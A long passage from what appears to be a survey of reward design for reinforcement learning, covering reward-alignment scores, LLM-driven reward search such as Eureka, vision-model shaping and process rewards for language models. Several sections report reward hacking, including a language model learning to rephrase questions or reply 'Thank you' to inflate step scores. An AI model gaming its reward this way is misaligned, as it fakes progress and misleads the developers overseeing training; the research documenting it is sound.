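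In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same was true in a harder version, where the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The advantage shrank when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that forced every square into one of the known terrain types, since lava could then be classified as the target.

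The caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in a complex task, and it can recover only rewards that resemble its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about uncertain cases.

Booth's results support part of the idea. At least 11 of the 30 experts submitted rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hardest, which is the kind of mistake the method assumes. But five submitted rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and the robot would draw the wrong conclusion from those. The error formula also doesn't account for habits that experts share, such as scoring conditions one at a time.

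### Scoring a reward against a person's judgement

The other response is to help the designer find the mistake before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns the preference check for driving rewards into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of recorded behaviours, a program calculates which of each pair has the higher return, and the coefficient measures how well they agree:

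σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1. This is the same rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used, with a person's ranking in place of one of the experiments.

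Suppose a reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so it scores above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked to the gamble. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them as that person would, so the coefficient σ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change σ, provided the behaviours compared start from the same situations.

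Eleven practitioners tried the coefficient on the hungry agent. In each round, they chose which of two rewards better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes. Most of the rewards were based on those from Booth's study. With only the rewards and the recordings, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also rated the work as less demanding, at 1.96 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.19.

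The test favoured the coefficient because the "expert" ranking came from the true metric. A real expert might be inconsistent and would have to spend time producing the ranking. Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 other practitioners the more realistic task of setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and participants could study 15 of the pairs. Everyone saw the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

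Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and with groups this small, one or two people could account for much of it. Agents trained on the task's standard reward landed there every time, so even the better group fell well short of what was possible. The coefficient also saved little work, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

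That led Muslimani and colleagues to have a program find the weights. A count of agreements doesn't show which way to adjust a weight, so they instead scored each comparison with a smooth function of the difference in returns, tanh(α × difference), which is positive when the reward agrees with the person and negative when it doesn't. The weights learned this way gave the lander a 70% success rate. The researchers also tried the method on Gran Turismo 7. Using 1,429 comparisons that favoured the faster lap, it raised the weight on progress from the usual 1 to 7, and the average lap at Sarthe fell from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Using comparisons that favoured aggressive driving, it learned almost no penalty for collisions. The resulting agents hit other cars more often than agents trained on the standard reward, but didn't finish significantly higher.

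### Correcting the goal or tuning to one learner

Designers change rewards for two easily confused reasons. In Booth's survey of 24 practitioners, seven had changed a reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because the agent had stopped improving. Eleven had responded to a lack of improvement by changing the algorithm or its settings (people could give several answers).

Designers may revise a reward to close a loophole, which corrects the statement of the goal, or to help a stuck agent, which usually tunes the reward to the learner. They can tell which is needed by comparing the returns of the wanted and unwanted behaviour, as in the loophole check. In the drinking example, the unwanted behaviour earns about 6 and the wanted behaviour −6.35, so the reward is wrong for any algorithm that might learn from it. If the wanted behaviour already earns more, any added guidance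 is specific to the agent being trained. Sophy's designers made both kinds of change.

Booth and colleagues advise defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that the designer can adjust freely as a setting of the algorithm. Knox recommends the same for the discount factor, γ. Engineers often lower γ to make learning more stable, but for a car that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 shrinks a reward 23 seconds away to a tenth of its value. If the same γ also defines the goal, rewards later in the drive hardly count toward it.

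Under Singh and colleagues' definition, the best training reward depends on the learner, so a team that will deploy one policy from one algorithm loses nothing by tuning the reward to that algorithm. Tuning causes problems when the team changes the algorithm, or when someone else copies the reward and treats it as a description of the task.

The walking humanoid shows that the line can be hard to draw. Anyone would reject the abrupt arm movements, so Seo and colleagues could fairly call their stronger penalties a correction. Yet the same penalties made PPO's robot too slow. Neither reward specifies how much speed a smoother walk is worth. If the team first wrote down the lowest speed and the roughest arm movement it would accept, it could judge both policies by those limits, regardless of the weights used to train them.

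## Handing the design work to language and vision models

Revising a reward by trial and error is usually called iterative reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also records a joking name, "graduate student descent". The process can take an engineer weeks. Language models can write the reward code and vision models can describe video of the robot, so since about 2023 researchers have built programs that run most of the process.

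### The loop that Eureka started

Most of these programs descend from *Eureka* (2023). The engineer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's source code and a fitness function, which scores a trained policy on the true metric. The program then repeats five steps:

1. A language model (originally GPT-4) writes a batch of reward functions as code.
2. The program trains one policy on each reward.
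3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the program keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. The program summarises in text how each term of that reward changed during training.
5. The language model reads the summary and writes a new batch of revised rewards.

The published version used 16 rewards per batch and five rounds, so one search trained up to 80 policies. The search addresses the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, but its candidate rewards come from a language model instead of a complete list of combinations.

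The first drafts vary a great deal, and some don't run at all. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* details one case in which a robot arm had to press a button. All eight rewards in the first batch ran, but after a million training steps each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. The program kept the best reward and reported to the model how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then revised the reward.

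Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026). However, the search could try dozens of rewards and pick the one that suited one learning algorithm and one performance measure. Booth's experiments suggest that a reward chosen this way may do worse with another algorithm, which the comparison doesn't test.

Two other early systems divided the work differently. Text2Reward gives the language model a short, hand-written outline of the environment and lets a person comment on videos of the result. Language to Rewards has the model set the weights of ready-made reward terms, and a planner then works out the robot's movements without training a policy.

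A trained network can also score the robot's behaviour directly, without reward code. *Robometer* (2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots that learns from comparisons of recorded attempts. But *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that large reward models take a lot of compute to run across thousands of simulated robots and are hard to correct when the policy misbehaves. Reward code takes little compute to run, and an engineer can read it.

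### A one-sentence brief for a racing car

Eureka needs a fitness function, which for some tasks is as hard to write as the reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to do without one. They gave a language model this brief for Gran Turismo 7: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They also gave it a commented list of the measurements available in the game, but no source code.

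In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards. A filter kept the five that best matched preferences collected in earlier rounds, and the program trained an agent on each. For every pair of agents, a vision model received the game's data and up to three minutes of video of each agent, cut into 15-second clips, and described the clips side by side. A language model read the descriptions and chose the better agent. The Bradley–Terry formula turned these choices into a ranking, and one of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote comments for the next round. The program then trained a final agent on the last round's reward for about as long as Sophy trains.

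Ma and colleagues ran this search ten times. They also ran ten searches that produced only one reward per round, as Text2Reward does, and ten in which a language model wrote the comments instead of a person. They tested each agent in four-lap races, starting it in last place against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars, and no more time off the course, than the worst of five Sophy agents.

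| Result | Ten rewards per round, human comments | One reward per round, human comments | Ten rewards per round, model comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid final agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Agents with a better average finish than Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

Sophy averaged 318 m from the leader, and a human expert who regularly ranks in the world's top 5% of players averaged 549 m. So a one-sentence brief and a few written comments can produce an agent that matches or beats one trained on a reward experts had refined for years. The comments mattered most for conduct, since without them the agents seem to have failed mainly by exceeding the limits on contact and time off the course. Without comments, the searches also tended to differ more in quality as the rounds went on.

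The conduct test covers only part of the "sportsmanship" named in the brief. It counts contact regardless of who caused it, so passing it is weaker evidence of sportsmanship than the approval of the stewards and test drivers who judged the original Sophy.

The search also replaced labour with computing. Its four rounds trained 20 agents in total, each for a fifth of Sophy's usual training time, which equals the training of four complete Sophy agents. Training one complete agent takes about ten days on a graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so a single search would take about 40 days on that equipment, plus ten for the final agent.

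### How well the models chose between drivers

To check the vision model's choices, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare some of the same pairs of agents on video. They agreed with each other 79% of the time, so some pairs were close or ambiguous. The vision model agreed with people 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of that accuracy came from the game's data. The model still agreed with people 71% of the time when it had the data but no video, compared with 63% when it had the video but no data, even though people had only the video. A team whose simulator can't report collisions and track limits should therefore expect worse choices from the model.

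The filter was meant to avoid training on bad rewards, but it probably contributed nothing. It used the trajectory alignment coefficient, which needed about 100 preferences to predict which reward would train the better agent, and each search collected only 40, ten per round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a similar check, which rejected any reward that scored a random robot above an expert one. That test was too easy to be useful, since none of about 600 model-written rewards failed it.

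The model-written rewards were much like Sophy's. All 200 rewards used for training in the main searches had terms for progress, collisions and track limits, and 91% discouraged jerky driving. Surprisingly, 55% rewarded driving near the centre line or a similar path, even though fast drivers use the full width of the track. The audit of driving rewards criticised this kind of shaping.

The weights explained much of the difference between good and bad rewards. Changing only the weights could make nearly every generated reward correlate almost perfectly with the best one. But an agent retrained on one of these adjusted rewards placed higher in races and collided more. Two rewards can agree closely on recorded races and still produce drivers that behave differently, because a newly trained driver gets into situations that the recordings don't contain.

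### Which parts of the loop help

New versions of the loop usually come with their own simulator, language model and training budget, which makes them hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs them under the same conditions. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for six published methods on 21 tasks. All but one trained 40 policies per search.

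REvolve was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks. It keeps several populations of rewards instead of a single winner, so a good idea in a losing reward can survive. No other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks, and four clearly helped:

- scoring the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, rather than the last one
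- giving the language model summarised feedback
- ranking rewards by whether the robot completed the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

Showing the model the simulator's source code and reporting on each reward term separately are central features of Eureka, but neither had a clear benefit, and neither did giving the model tips on reward engineering. The effects varied widely between tasks, so this doesn't prove that the three are useless, but a team building such a loop could reasonably start without them.

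With a budget of 16 rewards, revising them over several rounds of feedback instead of writing them all at once made little difference to Eureka's results on seven of ten manipulation tasks. On the other three, including inserting a peg and placing an object, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. Feedback therefore helps most when the first drafts don't already solve the task. Later rounds also bring diminishing returns, probably because the model mostly adjusts weights and rarely changes the structure of the reward.

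### Telling the model what went wrong

If the revisions are the weak part, a more specific diagnosis might improve them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on small grid puzzles. In one, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote extra rewards for the intermediate steps. A program then trained an agent briefly and used simple rules to diagnose problems. For example, if the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded in less than 20% of attempts, the program warned the model about possible reward hacking. The model could then revise the reward up to three times.

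One common fault they found, which they call reward flooding, was a repeatable bonus like the one in the bicycle experiment. The model had added a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. The other common fault was misreading the environment's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

With no extra reward, the agent solved the key-and-door puzzle 2.3% of the time. The table shows success rates with different kinds of help for that puzzle and a harder one in a corridor.

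| What the language model received | Key and door | Corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, no feedback | 58% | 31% |
| Success rate and average reward after each attempt | 69% | 12% |
| The same numbers and a fixed list of common faults | 88% | 71% |
| The numbers, the list and a diagnosis | 98% | 87% |

The fixed list accounts for much of the gain, and with ten runs per condition the further improvement from the diagnosis could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues then gave the model the list and a full description of the interface before its first attempt. They compared first attempts with revised ones for three language models on both puzzles. The average changed by −6 to +16 points after revision, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A team can therefore get much of the benefit with little effort by describing the interface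 fully and listing known faults in the first prompt.

A bad diagnosis can make a reward worse. Simulated running has no success flag, so the program recorded a success rate of zero next to an average reward of about 2,000 and reported reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. A one-legged hopper trained this way reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for a hopper trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes. Replacing the faulty rule stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. The rule compares the training reward with the true metric, so it can't work where nobody has defined that metric.

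### Vision models that supply a potential

A vision model can also guide a robot without writing any code. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a small vision model two images of a robot arm and ask which is closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these answers, and the program converts it into a potential:

Φ = 0.9 × σ(score)

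Here σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the success reward of 1. The robot receives the success reward plus the usual potential-based shaping, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged even if the model's answers are wrong.

Many of the vision models' answers were wrong. Their accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, and always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. On the five tasks where the answers were better than chance, the robots still learned faster than with the success reward alone. On the other two, the gain was slight. On a button-pressing task with 59% accuracy, the robots even learned faster than with a hand-written dense reward.

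The researchers also tried an existing method that adds the learned score to the reward without turning it into a potential. It worked about as well on two of the five tasks, but on the other three it interfered with learning and could lead to a worse policy. They also replaced the vision model with answers whose accuracy they controlled. Even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned to open a door, though more slowly at first than with good answers.

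It is therefore sensible to use a cheap, unreliable model to supply potentials, provided the task already has a correct success reward. A poor potential can still slow learning, as it did in the experiments with lava and walls.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a similar method for agents that follow a plan. A language model breaks the task into subgoals and scores how close the agent is to completing the current one, and the score serves as the potential. They argue that the best behaviour stays the same however wrong the scores are. Their formula, however, uses the old subgoal's score when the agent arrives in a state and the new subgoal's score when it leaves. Each time the subgoal changes, this leaves behind

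γ × (score for the old subgoal − score for the new one)

Suppose the agent picks up a key. The score for "get the key" is 1, and the score for the next subgoal, "open the door", is 0.2. The agent keeps a bonus of almost 0.8 that never cancels. If it can drop the key, wait for a new plan and pick the key up again, it may collect the bonus repeatedly. Using the new subgoal's score on arrival would fix this. The problem didn't appear in the paper's numerical check because the subgoal never changes in its three-state example.

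Models judge progress more accurately from text than these small vision models did from images. In *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), untuned models picked which of two situations was further along in text-based tasks about 93% of the time.

### Judging behaviour that a score can't describe

All these methods need a way to judge which behaviour is better, and a success rate can leave out a lot about how the task was done. Lee and colleagues asked for a simulated humanoid that walks up to a package, stands behind it and gently pushes it to a target. Eureka's search produced one that threw the package there. The throw counted as a success, and the summary of returns and reward terms given to the language model didn't show that the behaviour was wrong.

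Their own system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. A vision model scores each subtask from video and describes what went wrong, for example that the humanoid keeps throwing the package. RDA then revises the reward to correct the problem. On four humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely than Eureka and succeeded about as often. Another vision model, GPT-4.1, scored that comparison, so the result could partly reflect preferences the two models share.

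*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had two people watch 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it moved naturally. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely on simple manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids.

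Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs as they moved. To find out whether training caused this, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, and optimizing that reward better would not have fixed it.

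The worst case was a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on the benchmark's separate score for patients' preferences, but the searches didn't use that score.

A vision model might have missed these problems too. In BIRD, the model receives 20 evenly spaced frames from each attempt, or one frame every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. A brief spike in force would probably fall between two frames, and force is hard to see anyway. Some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered, but the model still scored those clips. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves, and they also found inaccurate task descriptions.

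The vision model was also least accurate on the best policies. On high-scoring clips, its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. These figures are tentative, and the benchmark score is a poor standard for humanoids. But if the pattern holds, a search that relies on such ratings will be less reliable at choosing between rewards once the rewards are good.

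The study had only two raters, both of whom had written the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). They left little doubt about the humanoids, though, giving them the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings. An engineer could have rejected those gaits after watching a few clips. But the raters could not have measured the force on the patient's arm from video either. Preventing excessive force takes a force sensor, or a simulator that reports contact forces, and a person who knows to set a limit before the search begins.

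## Building a dense reward for a language agent

A language model learning to solve mathematics problems or use tools may need guidance before its first success, just as the cube-lifting arm does. But the designer can't physically measure how far a partial proof is from a complete one, so they have to find another way to score the steps.

### From robot arm to written solution

The parts of the robot's problem all have counterparts in text.

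| Part | Robot arm | Mathematics | Web agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | Joint angles, position of the cube | The problem and the solution so far | The instruction, past actions and current page |
| Action | A speed for each joint | The next token or the next step | A click, typed text or a scroll |
| Sparse reward | 1 if the arm lifts the cube | 1 if the final answer matches | 1 if a checking model finds the task complete |
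| Possible hint | Distance from hand to cube | Estimated chance of a correct answer | Share of subgoals completed |

The designer has to decide how much text counts as one action. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats each line of a solution as an action. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also scores whole steps, but its algorithm learns token by token, where a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. It therefore puts each step's reward on the step's last token and gives the other tokens 0.

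In mathematics, adding a line to the solution always changes the state in the same way. A website is less predictable, and the current page doesn't show what the agent has already tried, so the web agent's state has to include its past actions.

### Format, language and length

Language model rewards also contain small hand-written terms. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that its reward had one term for a correct answer and a format term for putting the reasoning between two markers. The format term resembles a robot's posture term because it rewards how the attempt looks rather than whether it succeeds.

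Such a term can dominate early in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.1. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, only the format separates their rewards, and the model learns to format wrong answers correctly. This does little harm as long as a correct answer is worth much more. Cheng and colleagues left out format rewards, and their model, trained only on the verifier's reward, still matched one from an earlier project that had trained the same base model in a similar way.

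R1-Zero also mixed languages in its reasoning, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes to a base model trained on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's finding that this caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the text more readable. Stronger penalties had a similar effect on the humanoid, which walked more smoothly but more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that R1's reasoning stage used only rules for accuracy, format and language. DeepSeek added learned preference rewards in a later stage that covered all kinds of tasks.

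A length penalty plays the same role as the effort term in a robot's reward, and it can fail in the same way. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) rewards long steps less than short ones. When the penalty was too high, solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, shrank from an average of 6,164 tokens to 4,580, but performance collapsed. The model had learned to stop reasoning early, much as a walking robot with heavy penalties learns to stand still.

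### How a step gets its score

None of these terms measures progress towards the answer. A process reward model is a network meant to measure it by scoring each step of a solution instead of only the finished result. Developers train it on labelled steps, which they get in two main ways.

People can judge the steps. In the public dataset PRM800K, human raters marked whether each step of many mathematics solutions was correct. Cheng and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, and trained it to predict these marks. The labels are expensive because somebody has to read and understand every line.

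The other way is to have a language model finish an incomplete solution many times and label that solution with the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If 6 of 20 completions succeed, the label is 0.3. For each model they wanted to improve, Setlur and colleagues generated 20 completions for each of more than 300,000 incomplete solutions, or over 6 million completions. They concentrated on the first step after which no completion succeeded, since that is where a solution goes wrong.

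Human raters judge whether a step is correct, while the success rate measures how often the model succeeds after taking it. A correct step that leads to a dead end gets a rater's approval but lowers the success rate. A wrong step may keep a high success rate if the model usually notices and repairs the error.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a general language model to rate the work instead of training a separate scorer. It computes the score from the probabilities of all the possible ratings, so two steps with the same most likely rating can still get different scores. The paper reports that this feedback made reinforcement learning more sample-efficient in robotics and mathematics.

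### Adding up scores or rewarding progress

Even accurate scores can make a bad reward. Suppose a model's estimated chance of solving a problem is 0.3 after it reads the prompt, 0.5 after its first step, and 0.8 after its second, and it then writes its final answer. If the reward for each step is the estimate after that step, the two steps earn 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. If the model adds two more steps that only repeat what it has already written, the estimate stays at 0.8, so each added step earns another 0.8 and the total rises to 2.9.

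Adding a verifier's reward of 1 for the correct answer doesn't solve the problem, because a padded solution with a wrong answer still earns 2.9, more than the 2.3 for the short correct solution.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It treats the same estimates as a potential and rewards only changes in that potential. The table shows the padded solution with a discount factor of 1 and a final potential of 0.

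| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second step | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Empty step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Correct final answer | 0.8 | 0, by rule | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Whole solution | | | 0.7 |

Without the empty steps, the total is still 0.7. Every correct solution to this problem earns 0.7, whatever its route, and every wrong one earns −0.3. The verifier alone would give the same difference of 1.

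The flaw in summed scores does show up in practice. Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong model's chance of solving the problem from there. A strong model can solve the problem just as well after a restatement of the question, so restatements earned high rewards, and the model being trained learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

Cheng and colleagues saw a related failure with human labels. They trained a mathematics model on about 8,000 problems and rewarded it with the sum of its step scores. The run collapsed after 25 updates. After 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. In one attempt that shows why, the model spent three steps thinking about its approach and six carrying it out, with errors. The thinking scored well and the errors scored badly, so training made the model more likely to think about its approach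 and less likely to try to solve the problem.

### Taking the lowest score

Their remedy was to replace the sum with a minimum. The return from each step up to the worst one is the lowest score from that step onwards, and later steps get 0. In the worked example, the lowest score is 0.5 with or without the two empty steps, so padding doesn't increase the return.

| Training reward | Average on five benchmarks |
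| --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% |
| Verifier only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus verified answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Runs that used the lowest score also needed only about 30% as many updates as the verifier-only run to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Most of the gain in the combined reward's 53.3% average comes from a single benchmark of 40 problems, where it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards each reached 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, the averages are 46.0% for the combination, 45.4% for the lowest score and 45.3% for the verifier. The combination also came first with two other base models, by 2 and 2.7 points.

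This method gives up policy invariance because a minimum is not a difference of potentials. It can also penalise a solution for an error that the model later corrects. It only delayed reward hacking. In the run without verified answers, the step scores kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with nothing, or with "Thank you." The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless opening a high score without any information that the solution ended there.

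Verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this. But in another run, with the step rewards doubled, the verifier itself accepted some long and highly repetitive solutions as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Progress measured by another model

Setlur and colleagues reward a step for how much it changes a model's chance of success. If that model is the one in training, the average update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone, because the algorithm already compares the chance of success after each step with the average. A second model, which they call the prover, can supply new information.

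A prover that is too weak fails from every incomplete solution, and one that is too strong succeeds from nearly all of them, so neither separates good steps from bad ones. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. Adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy on a mathematics test by more than 6% over the outcome reward alone, and the models learned five to six times as fast. In earlier work, automatically labelled step rewards had added only 1–2%.

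They present their reward as related to potential functions, but it doesn't keep the guarantee. Each step is scored as

chance that the model succeeds + α × (change in the prover's chance)

where α was 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. A step gets credit only for its own progress, so nothing later takes that credit back.

Suppose the model can open a solution in two ways. The first gives it a 0.9 chance of success but lowers the prover's chance from 0.4 to 0.3. The second gives it a 0.7 chance but raises the prover's to 0.6. With α = 1, the first opening scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so training favours the second even though it is less likely to succeed. With the larger weights used in the paper, training would favour the second opening more strongly.

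The analysis therefore requires a prover that doesn't disagree too much with the model about which steps are good. True potential-based shaping would guarantee against the risk, but on average it would also leave a basic policy-gradient update unchanged. The method seems to be faster partly because it gives up that guarantee.

### Charging for length

Ai and colleagues start from the potential-based formula and change it deliberately. They cut each solution into about eight segments, at points where the model is uncertain about the next token. At each cut, they make the model answer immediately, in at most 16 tokens, and repeat this several times. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ. A segment then earns

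outcome + 0.3 × (γΦ(after) − Φ(before))

where γ is 1 for a very short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one. A short segment that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.8 changes the expression in brackets by 0.3, and a long one by only 0.22. A long segment that achieves nothing loses 0.08 at a potential of 0.8 but only 0.01 at a potential of 0.1. Length therefore costs little while the model is lost and more once it nearly has the answer.

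They compared this with GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the outcome and compares several attempts at each problem, and with MRT, an earlier method that adds a progress bonus. Each cell gives average accuracy on five benchmarks and average length in tokens.

| Model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
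| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

The length-dependent γ explains only part of the reduction in tokens. With γ fixed at 0.9, solutions to AIME 2024 problems still averaged 6,955 tokens, compared with 8,772 under GRPO and 6,164 under the full method. The potential may explain some of the rest, because it rewards a model for being ready to answer early.

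MRT's bonus is the final outcome minus the potential before the step. Ai and colleagues argue that this encourages a model to get into trouble on purpose so that it can collect a larger bonus for recovering. They point to late-training spikes in how often the potential fell. But in the formula they give, the potential is already fixed when the model chooses the step. The earlier step that caused the trouble gets no share of the bonus, so the spikes may have another cause.

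A γ that depends on length breaks policy invariance, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge. They instead prove the weaker property that any correct solution earns more than any incorrect one if the shaping weight is below 0.5. At their weight of 0.3, a correct solution earns at least 0.7 and an incorrect one at most 0.3.

As with the driving rewards, putting the outcomes in the right order doesn't settle what happens when success is uncertain. Take a long step that leads to success 90% of the time and a short one that leads to success 89% of the time, and assume the potential equals the chance of success. Leaving out Φ(before), which is the same for both,

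long step: 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.90 = 1.143

short step: 0.89 + 0.3 × 1 × 0.89 = 1.157

The short step earns a higher reward although it succeeds less often. At these settings, the reward can be higher for a shorter step even if that step lowers the success rate by as much as two percentage points. A company that pays for every token may want that tradeoff, but it should know about it when using this reward.

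### Subgoals for web agents

Tasks on websites take many actions, and the result can't be checked exactly against an answer key. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to split each task into subgoals. For example, to open the first item on a to-do list, an agent must log in to the site, find the list, review it and open the item. A checking model marks when the agent completes each subgoal. The method interpolates between these points, so that progress rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt. A network learns to predict this progress, and the agent earns a reward for each increase and loses reward for each decrease.

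They tested the method, MiRA, on 165 tasks across five kinds of website, using a model with 12 billion parameters.

| Training | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only the outcome | 35.1% |
| MiRA without the progress reward | about 35% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

The progress reward therefore accounts for about 8 points. It also gives the smaller model access to Gemini's knowledge of how to do the tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of that knowledge from the value of the potential-based form. A run that gave a fixed bonus for each subgoal would have helped separate the two.

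Agents succeeded in 79% of the attempts where they completed every subgoal, but only 60% of successful attempts included every subgoal. In the rest, the agent found a different route, so a fixed bonus for each subgoal would reward some valid solutions less than others.

Wang and colleagues say they follow a "pragmatic shaping perspective" rather than the classical theorem, although they also write that the progress reward doesn't bias the agent away from the true task. Their formula leaves out the discount factor and has no rule that sets the potential to 0 at the end. An agent that completes three of the four subgoals and then stops can keep the reward for all three, whereas in the worked example that reward was subtracted in the last row of the table.

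After training, the agent got stuck midway in about 21% of attempts, down from 33% after imitation alone. But it ended about 31% of attempts with a wrong result, more than before. Wang and colleagues saw this increase in all their trained agents, so the progress reward can't be the only cause. They blame the large reward for finishing and a checking model that often accepts the right page without reading the answer. Letting the agent keep its progress reward after a wrong result could make this worse, but they didn't test that.

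### A test with an exact answer

The theorem still holds for an agent that uses tools if the potential can depend on the agent's whole history. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves this for tasks with a fixed maximum number of steps, under the usual rules for the discount factor and the final potential.

They also tested it in a setting where they could calculate the best policy. An agent has to identify a hidden target using tools that give uncertain evidence. It can answer at any time, but each tool call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The researchers trained small networks on different rewards and compared each trained policy with several known strategies.

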